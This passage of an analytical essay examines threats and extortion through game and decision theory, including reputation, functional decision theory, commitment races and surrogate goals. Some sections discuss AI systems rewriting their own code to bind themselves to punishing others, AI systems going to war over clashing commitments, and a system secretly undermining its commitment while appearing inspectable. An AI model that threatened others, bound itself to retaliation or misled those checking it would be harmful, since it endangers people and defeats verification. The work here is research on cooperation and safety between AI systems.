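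A series of threats has the same form, with the target in the store's role and the threateners in the rivals'. Entering corresponds to making a threat, accepting to complying, and fighting to refusing. In the running example, adding 10 to each of the target's payoffs and then dividing by 40 gives a = 0.25 without changing any of its choices. Dividing the threatener's payoffs by 15 gives b = 2/3. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below b, so the threshold is the same as before.

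Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by assuming that the rivals see a small chance that the store likes fighting. A store that doesn't like fighting can then gain by acting as if it did, because once it gives way, every later rival will know that it doesn't and will enter. In their worked example, the rivals initially put the chance at one in ten, and b is one half. Every rival then stays out until only three are left, whether the series began with 10 towns or 1,000. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly conclude that fighting early entrants can be rational even though each fight loses money, because it deters others.

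Reputation is harder to build in the running example. Kreps and Wilson assume that the store gains more from keeping one rival out than it loses in a fight. Refusing a committed threat leaves the target 40 worse off than complying, while preventing a later threat saves it only 10. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than four later threats. If the target expects only two or three more, it should comply with this one, unless it has some other reason to refuse.

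If the same threatener keeps coming back, it also has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that both sides may then keep fighting, much as in a price war, even though each is almost certain at the outset to lose by it in the short run. Reputation is of little use to a target that will face only one threat or a threatener that will make only one.

#### A disposition to follow the best policy

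Such a target may still be safe if the threatener can predict what it will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. She then sends the target a letter to tell him that the program is running.

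Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, one should choose the act with the best effects. The program is already running, and the target can't change that. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000, so he pays. The blackmailer chose him because she foresaw this. He would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind himself to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different theory, in which an agent asks which result of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The blackmailer made her prediction by modelling how the target reasons, so her prediction and his decision both depend on the same procedure. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. If the target's procedure leads him to pay, she will have predicted this and started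 the program, and he loses $1,000, but if it leads him to refuse, she will have predicted that and left him alone. He would therefore refuse even if he received the letter, and because she predicts this, he never receives it.

This result survives a few mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 0.09 percent of cases, refusing costs him $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 he would lose by being someone who pays. The break-even point is 0.1 percent. (The paper has him paying at an error rate of 0.011 percent, presumably a slip for 0.11, since at 0.011 percent refusing would cost him only $110 on average.)

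In the running example, the target should refuse if the threatener mistakes a refuser for a complier less than 20 percent of the time. If the harm were 500 instead of 50, that threshold would fall to 2 percent. So the size of the harm matters to the target once the threatener can make mistakes, though it made no difference to a threatener that knew what the target would do.

The main argument for this theory starts from a premise that causal decision theorists accept, that the target should bind himself to refuse if he gets the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself is rational, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. The target then needs no binding device, and the approach works even if he didn't see the threat coming.

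The same disposition makes promises believable. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. A causal decision theorist knows that once she is safe she will have no reason to pay, so she can't honestly say that she will, and he leaves her there. Someone who follows functional decision theory would pay, so she gets the lift. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner, who can't make his promise of silence binding, needs such a disposition and a kidnapper who can recognise it.

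The least developed part of the theory is the claim that the prediction depends on the decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which things depend on a decision in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the field. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, explains the difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If a procedure is a mathematical function that results in refusal, supposing that it resulted in payment is like supposing that a correct sum had a different answer, and nobody has a good account of what would follow. Levinstein and Soares defend the theory in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), but accept that it has conceptual problems of its own.

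The disposition also has a practical limit, because it protects only a target whose reasoning the threatener can model. Few human blackmailers can do that reliably with strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a computer program is easier to copy than a brain, so prediction may be easier when the target is a program.

### Gauthier and Kavka on costly intentions

Philosophers argued about such dispositions long before functional decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares name David Gauthier among those with related ideas. Gauthier's disagreement with Gregory Kavka grew out of nuclear deterrence. Kavka argued in 1978 that a state could be justified in intending to retaliate against a nuclear attack if the intention prevented the attack, even though retaliating would be wrong.

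Kavka's best-known example, from 1983, involves a toxin that makes people very ill for a day but does no lasting harm. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money will arrive in the morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka thought you couldn't form that intention just to get the money, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do.

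A target planning to refuse is in a similar position, because it benefits from intending to refuse but only loses by actually refusing. If Kavka was right, a rational target with no binding device and no reputation to protect can't sincerely intend to refuse a committed threat. A threatener who understands this has no reason to be deterred when the target announces that it will refuse.

Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is also rational to act on it, even when deterrence has failed, and this supports the refuser. By 1994, he had adopted a narrower rule, under which you should carry out a plan only if this leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Someone who has received the million should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The hitchhiker should pay the driver, because she would otherwise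 have died. But a threatener whose threat has failed should drop it, because carrying it out gives -5 and never having made it would have given 0.

The narrower rule also counts against refusal. If a committed threatener ignores the target's policy, sticking to the policy gives the target -50, whereas without it the target would have complied and lost only 10. Under the rule, the target should therefore give in, and a threatener who expects this has a reason to go ahead. This doesn't hurt the target if both sides follow the rule and neither has a binding device, because the threatener can't make a credible threat. But a target that follows the rule is vulnerable to threateners who don't.

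### When the threat comes anyway

Committed refusers will still receive some threats. The threatener may have misjudged the target or never heard of the commitment, or it may not care what it stands to lose. The refuser then gets -50 when it could have had -10 by complying.

Schwarz thinks refusing after the demand has been made is insane. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but can make mistakes. A defender of functional decision theory would tell you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz can't see how this is relevant to someone who has already received the demand: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

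The defenders reply that we should judge the policy. Suppose a threatener mistakes refusers for compliers 5 percent of the time. Among 1,000 refusers, it threatens 50, who lose 2,500 in total, an average of 2.5 for each of the 1,000. It threatens all of 1,000 compliers, who lose 10,000, an average of 10. Nobody can have the refusers' average and also give in when the threatener makes a mistake, because a person who plans to refuse only until somebody threatens him is a complier. A threatener that predicts well will recognize this and threaten him.

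Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he doesn't think this shows that they choose rationally. He thinks the average matters to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but that for someone already facing a choice, the more relevant question is which theory gives better results in that choice, however it came about. Each of the 50 unlucky refusers would have saved 40 by complying. He adds that the average depends on the surroundings, since someone could punish people for using functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude such cases as unfair, because the outcome depends on how the agent decides and not just on what it does. They admit they have no formal definition of a fair problem, and Schwarz doubts that any independent definition would always favour their theory.

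Schwarz also points out that ordinary causal reasoning can lead a target to refuse if he is proud enough to prefer that both he and the blackmailer be harmed rather than give in. A blackmailer who knows this about him will choose someone else. In the running example, the target has to value his pride at more than 40.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith's formula for anger gives a rough idea of how much temper a target needs in order to refuse. A target who expected his policy to prevent threats, and now faces a committed one, can get at most -10, so his frustration is 10. Refusing is then worth -50 + 50θ to him and complying is worth -10 − 100θ, so he refuses if θ is above about 0.27. The threatener needed a θ of only 0.01 to carry out the threat. With these numbers, anger does much more to make threats credible than to make refusals credible.

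Some of the dispute goes away if we read functional decision theory as a theory of commitment. Both camps agree that a target should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the threat arises, but they disagree about what is rational afterwards. On the commitment reading, the target commits once, as early as it can, to acting in every situation as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. It then refuses in the same cases as a follower of functional decision theory. If a threat comes anyway, the target can admit that refusing is against its interests at that moment and still refuse because of its commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe their agents as acting the way they would ideally have precommitted to act, but they hold that this is the rational choice, and we drop that claim if we read the theory as one of commitment.

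The commitment reading makes the target's behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why the target would keep the commitment. A forfeit of more than 40 would make the target keep it, and so might a programmer who built the target to refuse. A person who has merely resolved to refuse is in much the same position as someone trying to win the million in Kavka's toxin puzzle. A commitment also can't influence a threatener who decided before it was made.

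People do sometimes keep resolutions that they would rather drop, such as getting up early, so Kavka may have been too pessimistic about what we can intend. But getting up early means losing only an hour's sleep. We would need evidence about real people to know how many would hold out when giving in means a loss of 10 and refusing means a loss of 50. A threatener will have to guess how likely the target is to refuse, and the resolution will deter the threatener only if that guess is above two thirds.

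## When both sides can commit first

A target that commits to refusing hopes that the threatener will find out and not make the threat. The threatener can likewise commit to making the threat whatever the target's policy is, and to carrying it out if the target refuses, in the hope that the target will find out and comply. This is the main objection to the case for refusing. If a threatener ought to adapt to a committed target, then a target ought to adapt to a committed threatener, and the argument for refusing doesn't settle which of them should adapt.

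### Fixed and responsive policies

Call a party fixed if it will follow its policy whatever the other side's policy turns out to be. Call it responsive if it finds out the other side's policy and does what is best against it. A fixed threatener makes a binding threat even to a target it knows will refuse. A fixed target refuses even when it knows that the threatener is bound. In the running example, this gives four cases, with the threatener's payoff first:

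| | Target fixed | Target responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener fixed | (-5, -50) | (10, -10) |
| Threatener responsive | (0, 0) | undetermined |

The case for refusing assumes that the threatener will adjust to what the target has committed to do. A target committed to refusing does well against such a threatener, but a committed threatener has the same advantage over a target who adjusts. If both are committed, the threatener carries out the threat and both get their worst outcome.

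If both sides are responsive, two results are possible. If the threatener expects the target to comply, it binds itself and makes the threat, and the target's best reply is to comply. If it expects a refusal, it makes no threat. Either expectation would be correct, and the payoffs don't determine which result occurs.

Suppose the two results are equally likely, so that the last cell averages (5, -5). The game is then Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side does best by being fixed if the other is responsive, and responsive if the other is fixed. The game therefore has two equilibria, combinations in which neither side would gain by changing only its own policy. In one, the threatener is fixed, the target is responsive, and the target pays. In the other, the target is fixed, the threatener is responsive, and nobody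 makes a threat. The same is true for any average strictly between (10, -10) and (0, 0).

A party that doesn't know the other's policy must guess how likely the other is to be fixed. With these numbers, the target should be fixed only if it puts the chance of meeting a fixed threatener below one in nine. The threatener should be fixed if it puts the chance of meeting a fixed target below one in two. This is lower than the two-thirds limit in the previous section because a responsive threatener can still expect to gain something from a responsive target. The target has to be much surer that the other side isn't fixed because it loses much more than the threatener if both are. If the harm were 500 instead of 50, the target's limit would fall to about one in a hundred, so a threatener can make fixed targets rarer by threatening something worse.

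There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side commits at random. If the threatener commits one time in nine and the target one time in two, neither can gain by changing its odds, and the two commitments collide in one encounter out of 18.

### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what may follow among "consequentialists", meaning agents that look only at the expected results of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

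An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which one commits earlier in time. It can learn this just by thinking. An agent that works out what its opponent will probably do may find that its best reply is to yield, and it would then have done better to commit without thinking about it. Each agent therefore benefits from committing early, when it knows least, even though all of them would benefit if everyone learned more before committing.

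In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two artificial intelligences both want to defend themselves. After thinking about game theory for a while, each alters itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying differently. One thinks a party is bullying if it demands more than its share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

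The two formulas often agree, but they can differ by a lot. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and one has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each party 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the party with the limited use and 67 to the other. If each has committed to the formula that favours it, their demands will total 117.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do so before they are wise enough. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, he replies that software, unlike people, can bind itself by changing its own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't make the threat binding. He also suspects that some AI systems would be harder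 to retaliate against than people are, and that reputation would restrain them less, partly because their threats could be more devastating. He presents these arguments tentatively and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one, although in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. On this view, an agent can choose its commitment before examining its opponent, and can take as long as it likes to choose. Since both sides know they are choosing without having examined each other, both will keep their demands modest and their punishments proportionate, so that a small clash does little damage.

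The post illustrates this with a pie. Each side commits to taking 51 percent. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus another half a percent of the pie for every percent its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment reduces the other side's share, which triggers more punishment, until both end up with 47 percent. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie, which is much better than a war. But the losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. If both sides demand 60 percent, each is left with 20, and if both demand two thirds, nothing is left. The scheme works only if the two sides' ideas of a fair share are already close.

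The author soon had doubts. On 13 April 2025, the author noted that the argument requires each side to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by it, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. Three days later, the author described a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that have made themselves impossible to influence.

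### Boulders and delegates

A sensible driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards the car. A policy of never swerving for boulders wouldn't deter them, because boulders don't choose whom to hit. This gives a threatener a reason to become as much like a boulder as it can. Before making its demand, it can give up its ability to bargain, learn about the target or change its mind. Or it can keep these abilities and send a delegate with no authority to discuss terms. Companies sometimes do this with customer service staff who can reject a complaint but can't approve a refund. Arguing with them is pointless, so many customers give up.

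The usual reply is that the target should consider where the boulder came from. If someone made it expecting drivers to swerve, the driver is dealing with its maker, just as the customer is dealing with the company. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing punishes the earlier decision to turn into a rock, even if only the rock is left when the target refuses. The target should therefore refuse to give in to anything that somebody shaped to influence the target, and swerve for everything else. The willing killer counts as a natural boulder if he always enjoyed killing, but not if he trained himself to enjoy it because he expected people to pay.

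Threateners will try to hide where their boulders came from. The commenter thinks this would stop working because targets would come to suspect every boulder. But suspecting every boulder also harms the target. Suppose it loses 10 by swerving and 50 by being hit, and can't tell artificial boulders from natural ones. If it never swerves, nobody will bother to make boulders for it, but every natural one will hit it. This policy leaves the target better off only if it would otherwise have met more than four artificial boulders for every natural one.

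The post's author found a more awkward flaw. A target could refuse artificial boulders in general but yield to any whose maker committed before knowing that the target would make this exception. The exception would save the target from some collisions, and it wouldn't encourage anyone to make boulders, because it applies only to makers who didn't know about it. So a sensible target seems to have good reason to adopt it. But then an agent that turns itself into a boulder early, before learning how others will respond, does very well, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thought that proportionate punishment could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer claimed that agents could easily avoid the race.

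The threatener can also adopt a rule of ignoring anything shaped to influence it. The target's policy of refusing was shaped to influence the threatener, so a threatener following this rule would ignore the policy and go ahead with the threat. The target can answer that only the threat leaves the other side worse off than if the two had never interacted. This difference is real and may show which side is behaving badly, but it will change what happens only if the threatener cares about it or expects others to act on it.

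### Which equilibrium to expect

There are several reasons to expect the equilibrium without threats. Targets can help one another by refusing, because a threatener that can't tell its targets apart profits less from threats when it knows that more of them will refuse. People and other evolved creatures often strongly dislike being exploited, so a threatener that assumes everyone will give in risks a series of damaging fights, and its victims may join forces against it. Fair demands are also less risky than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agent will accept them. The most common argument is that a collision between commitments is wasteful and very intelligent agents will find some way to avoid waste.

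Some of these considerations also help threateners. Each threatener known to carry out its threats makes targets more willing to comply with the next, so threateners benefit from one another's stubbornness too. Agents can also avoid collisions without eliminating threats. Nobody suffers the threatened harm if the target complies, so intelligent agents that wanted only to avoid waste might settle on that equilibrium.

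In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) describes a further problem with the argument from waste. A conflict that both sides regret may still have resulted from a good gamble by one of them. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the target is fixed. Its expected payoff is then 7 if it is fixed and 4 if it is responsive, so it chooses to be fixed. If its estimate is right, one in five such threats ends in (-5, -50), even though the threatener has made no error.

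Agents that can read each other's code can avoid some kinds of waste. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. They can solve this if each uses a program that cooperates only when the other player's program is identical to itself. But DiGiovanni points out that this works because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating and lack only a way to secure it. In bargaining, the threatener prefers (10, -10) to (0, 0) and the target prefers the reverse, so reading each other's code doesn't settle which outcome to choose.

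A popular proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this removes the problem only if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the same policy, or if the other side will observe the policy and adapt to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. An agent that adopts the policy is itself refusing to adapt to the other side, for fear of being exploited, and the other side may reason the same way.

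Agents may not all adopt the same policy, because the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with. An AI system will have learned to push hard if its opponents mostly gave in, and to be cautious if they were mostly stubborn. Even agents that accept the same theory of rational choice may model a situation differently or notice different things about each other. They may also have to bargain long before they reach their full capabilities.

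Functional, or updateless, decision theory doesn't remove the difficulty either. DiGiovanni says that if both agents follow it and neither lets its demand depend on what it learns about the other's, they are back to playing Chicken blind. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive straight, and their expectations may not match. Such an agent needn't avoid learning things, because it can learn something without acting on it, but it has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. If they depend on too many, others can exploit it, and if they depend on too few, it will get into collisions it could have avoided. It has to make that decision using its initial beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs will decide differently.

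Greater intelligence may not help much either. Many problems don't get harder as the solver improves, so a sufficiently capable system will eventually solve them. Bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself, because the other side improves as you do. Both sides may find better ways to cooperate, but they also find better ways to get a little more than their share.

DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are weak and that people are too confident in them. His position seems reasonable, because the advantages of moderate demands should make collisions uncommon but don't guarantee that a particular target will be safe if it refuses.

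All of this also depends on whether the two sides can see each other's commitments. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find it much easier than people do to make their commitments credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about a world with several powerful AI systems, gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers once imagined that such systems would have compact designs that others could inspect, but systems trained by current methods are large and hard to interpret. People share an evolutionary history that helps them read one another, while two AI systems trained separately may have less in common. A system could also secretly arrange something in the outside world that undermines its commitment, then make itself easy to inspect.

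The essay considers using a much more powerful system as an arbitrator to check everyone's commitments, but it is unclear how much more powerful the system would have to be. Researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have a map of the neurons' connections. The arbitrator might therefore use more resources than the agreements it made possible were worth. Relying on existing trust would take fewer resources. If A and C can't read each other but both can trust B, B can vouch for each to the other.

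A commitment wins no concessions if the other side can't see it, so both sides would have less reason to race to commit first if commitments were hard to see. But a target would then also be unable to prove that it will refuse to comply with a threat.

### Extortion in a fixed order

The race disappears if something outside the game determines who commits first. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, study games of this kind. The players commit one after another, and each can make its action depend on the actions of those who commit later. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

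| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Without commitments, the column player prefers left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses top and each gets 2. If the column player first commits to answering top with right and bottom with left, the row player gets 0 from top or 1 from bottom, so it chooses bottom and the column player gets 3. Committing unconditionally to left or to right would not have achieved this, because the threat works only if the column player's move depends on the row player's.

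Harrenstein and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the best commitment of this kind in a two-player game. The player who commits first picks the outcome it likes best and threatens to answer any other action by its opponent with the response that hurts the opponent most. If the opponent would still refuse, the first player tries its next-best outcome, and so on. The procedure leaves out the harm the punishments would do to the first player, because a successful threat never has to be carried out.

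They define an extortion as a set of commitments in which each player makes the best commitment available to it, given the commitments made earlier. In the running example, the result is (10, -10) if the threatener commits first and (0, 0) if the target does. The definition covers both cases, so a target that commits first to refusing takes part in an extortion just as much as a threatener that commits first to punishing, which is the symmetry objection in formal terms.

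Harrenstein and colleagues impose an order on commitments because commitments made independently can contradict each other. For example, the row player might commit to playing top if the column player plays left and bottom otherwise, while the column player commits to playing right if the row player plays top and left otherwise. No pair of moves satisfies both commitments. The order also ensures that each player knows what earlier players have committed to. Without that knowledge, players can make commitments that hurt them both. In another of their examples, each player has a commitment it would like to make, but both get 0 if they each commit without knowing that the other has. The paper assumes that circumstances determine the order and doesn't examine how, although this is what matters in a commitment race.

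Committing early isn't always an advantage, either. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who visibly commits to one move will lose.

### Nash's threat game

An older approach lets both sides commit to threats and then assumes that they will reach a deal. In 1953, the mathematician John Nash published a model in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail and is bound to do it. The two sides then divide what is at stake according to his bargaining solution, measuring their gains from the outcome that would result if both carried out their threats. Harrenstein and colleagues cite this threat game as an important early example of threats in bargaining theory.

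Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Without threats, Nash's solution gives each of them 50. Now suppose that one of them can make the threat from the running example, so that failure would leave it with -5 and the target with -50. Reaching a deal now improves their combined position by 155, from -55 to 100, and each gets half of that improvement on top of its threat payoff:

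threatener: -5 + 77.5 = 72.5

target: -50 + 77.5 = 27.5

The threat moves 22.5 from the target to the threatener, although nobody carries it out. Every further 10 of threatened harm to the target would bring the threatener another 5.

The threatener's own loss matters as much as the target's in this model. If the threatener lost 10 more by carrying out the threat, its share would fall by 5. A threat that would hurt it more than the target would leave it with less than 50. Luce and Raiffa's view that a threat must hurt the target more, which Schelling rejected, is therefore correct here. The results differ because Schelling's threatener makes a demand that the target can only accept or refuse, whereas Nash's parties bargain over the terms, so the target can take advantage of the threatener's wish to avoid its own loss.

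In Nash's model, the power to do harm adds to bargaining strength, much as a good offer from someone else does. A target committed to ignoring threats rejects that premise and still insists on the 50 it would have had without the threat, while a threatener committed to Nash's solution insists on 72.5. Their claims total 122.5 out of 100, so there will be no deal, and the threatener will have to carry out its threat.

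## Responses other than always refusing

A target that always refuses gets -50 whenever a committed threatener goes ahead anyway. It can reduce this loss by complying some of the time, though not so often that making threats benefits the threatener. It can also arrange for threats to target something it doesn't really care about, so that carrying one out does no real damage.

### Complying some of the time

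Yudkowsky described probabilistic refusal in a work of online fiction in which children play the ultimatum game with 12 sweets. A child who is offered fewer than six accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better on average by offering six. Rejecting every low offer would also discourage such offers, but it would waste more sweets, and a low offer may be an honest mistake.

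Mikhail Samin has extended the rule to threats. Suppose the other side would get F by dealing fairly. If it makes an unfair demand instead, it gets D if you comply and L if you refuse. When you comply with probability p, the demand is worth pD + (1 − p)L to the other side, which is less than F as long as

p < (F − L)/(D − L).

You comply as often as you can while staying below that limit. This table shows only the payoffs to the side making the demand.

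| Case | Fair dealing (F) | You comply (D) | You refuse (L) | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An offer of 4 out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6 |
| An offer of 1 out of 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5/9 |
| Samin's game of Chicken | 2 | 5 | -100 | 102/105 |
| The running example | 0 | 10 | -5 | 1/3 |

A proposer who offers you 4 out of 10 keeps 6 if you accept. If you accept such offers just under five times in six, the proposer averages slightly less than the 5 that an even split would have guaranteed. You still get 4 most of the time, whereas you would always get nothing from these offers if you rejected everything below half.

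In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash is worth -100. Samin treats a coin toss to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Against someone committed to going straight, you can swerve up to just over 97 percent of the time without leaving them better off than the coin toss would. If you swerve 97 percent of the time, the other driver averages 1.85. You crash in three encounters out of 100, but if you never swerved against such a driver, you would crash in all of them.

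In the running example, fair dealing means making no threat, so the target can comply just under a third of the time. This matches the earlier result that a threat is no longer worth making once the chance of refusal exceeds two thirds. If the threat comes anyway, the target loses 10 a third of the time and 50 otherwise, which averages about 37, compared with 50 for always refusing. The policy is also better than always complying until the threatener's error rate reaches about 27 percent, compared with 20 percent for always refusing.

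The improvement is much smaller here than in Chicken because this threatener loses so little when the target refuses. If the threatener lost 500 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, the target could comply 98 percent of the time. If it lost only 0.1, the target could comply about one time in 100. If it could drop the threat after a refusal and lose nothing, the target would have to refuse every time. Probabilistic refusal is therefore little better than always refusing when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat.

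### Problems with probabilistic refusal

The target has to stick to the result of the draw, so it needs the same binding devices or disposition as a target that always refuses. Other people also can't tell from one decision whether the target followed the rule, so it may need a long public record to convince them that it does.

Repeated offers cause another problem. Suppose a proposer offers you 1 out of 10 and, if you reject that, offers 5. If you treat each offer separately, you accept the first just under 5/9 of the time and the second always. The proposer then averages about 7.2 and you average about 2.8. You can prevent this by making your first rejection final, or by applying the rule only to the proposer's last offer and rejecting all earlier ones. But people sometimes return with a better offer for good reasons, such as learning that their alternative to a deal is worse than they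 had thought. If you can't distinguish them from hagglers, you will either lose some good deals or let hagglers keep exploiting you.

The rule also needs a figure for a fair share, and the parties may disagree about it in good faith. In the previous section's division of 100, the Nash solution gave each party 50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave them 33 and 67. A party who thinks 50 is fair and is offered 33 will accept just under 75 percent of the time, so about one deal in four fails. That is far better than a war over the difference, but it is a heavy loss if it happens in every dispute. The parties may disagree even more about fairness when they negotiate over many things at once. A party could revise its idea of fairness when others keep rejecting its offers, but that would give others a reason to reject them.

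Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) had earlier suggested a way to handle such disagreements without randomness. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, and the other side thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. You can settle on 11 for the other side and 10 for yourself. Each side then gets less than the other was willing to give it, so neither gains by insisting on its own idea of fairness. When no such intermediate deal exists, you can achieve the same thing by accepting the deal on offer with some probability and otherwise letting negotiations break down.

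A target may also not know the threatener's payoffs. If it thinks the threatener would gain 10 from compliance but the true figure is 12, it will comply a third of the time when it should stay below 29 percent, and the threat becomes profitable. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse outright, and one with partial knowledge to choose a probability of complying that is low enough to be safe.

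There still seems to be no general formal theory from which the rule for threats follows. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's 2013 idea for games with several players by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. It takes those sets as given, so one still has to decide what belongs in them. The rule for threats also doesn't settle who should adapt to whom when both sides can commit.

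### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal reduces the harm itself. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he worked at the time. A year later, Baumann named the idea and gave an example of it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

Alice wants money, but she wants even more to stay alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She therefore gives herself a new goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

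People can't easily change what they want in this way, so Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems. The target in the running example could get the same effect by handing its decision to a delegate, either a person or a program, and making the delegate care about some harmless act exactly as much as the real harm. The act should make the threatener worse off by 5, as carrying out the original threat would.

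| Outcome | Threatener | Delegate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the delegate complies | 10 | -10 | -10 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | -5 | -50 | 0 |

The delegate chooses between -10 and -50, just as the target did, so it will comply in the same cases. The threatener's payoffs haven't changed either. The only difference is that the target loses nothing when the threatener carries out the threat. In the equilibrium where both sides commit at random, their commitments conflict in one encounter out of 18. A surrogate goal would prevent the target's entire loss from these conflicts, which averages 2.8 per encounter.

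#### Why the threatener has no reason to object

The threatener is as likely to get its 10 as before and loses no more if it fails. A commitment to refuse, by contrast, removes its chance of getting the 10 and may lead the threatener to punish the target for committing.

However, the threatener has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if carrying out either threat would be equally bad for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda suggests making the harmless act slightly less bad for the threatener than the harmful act it replaces. If the threatener lost 4.9 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, the 0.1 difference would compensate it a little for trusting an unfamiliar arrangement. The target could also make its delegate slightly less likely to comply with threats of real harm. But this could hurt the target if a threatener doesn't understand the arrangement and threatens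 real harm anyway.

#### What has to be credible

The threatener has to believe that the delegate will respond to a threat of the harmless act as it would to a threat of the real harm. The target has a motive to cheat, since it loses 10 if the delegate complies and nothing if the delegate refuses. If the target could take back the decision after hearing the threat, it would refuse. A threatener who suspects this will threaten the real harm instead. So the target has to give up control of the decision in a way that the threatener can check.

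Alice also has a reason to keep her new goal secret once she has it, because anyone who learns of it can threaten her with a sphere. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building an AI system with the surrogate goal from the start. He hopes that advanced systems could check each other's goals by running faithful simulations, though here too, large trained systems are difficult to inspect. If the threatener isn't convinced, the target is no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because the delegate responds to threats of real harm as before.

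Some commitments are easier to check than a commitment to a goal, which isn't directly visible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can verify by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use a certain action.

#### Choosing the goal

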